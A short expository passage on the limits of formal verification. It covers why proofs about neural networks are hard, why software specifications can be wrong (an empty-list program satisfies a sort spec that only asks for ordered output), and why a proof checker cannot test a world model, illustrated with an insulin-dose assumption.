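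The gain is more limited for neural networks. Many of the properties developers would like to prove are false because adversarial examples exist. Even when a property is true, the shortest proof a verifier can find may involve an enormous number of cases. AI might discover better ways to verify particular networks, or design networks that are easier to verify.

Even when proofs become easier to produce, people have to check that the theorem matches what they meant. Software specifications are easier to get wrong than famous conjectures, which usually take a few lines to state and whose meaning mathematicians agree on. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. AI can help by proposing missing requirements and searching for absurd solutions like this one, but people still have to decide which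 outcomes are acceptable.

A proof checker cannot test a world model against reality. It can confirm that a dose is safe if each unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 3 mmol/L, but only measurements on patients can show whether that assumption holds.
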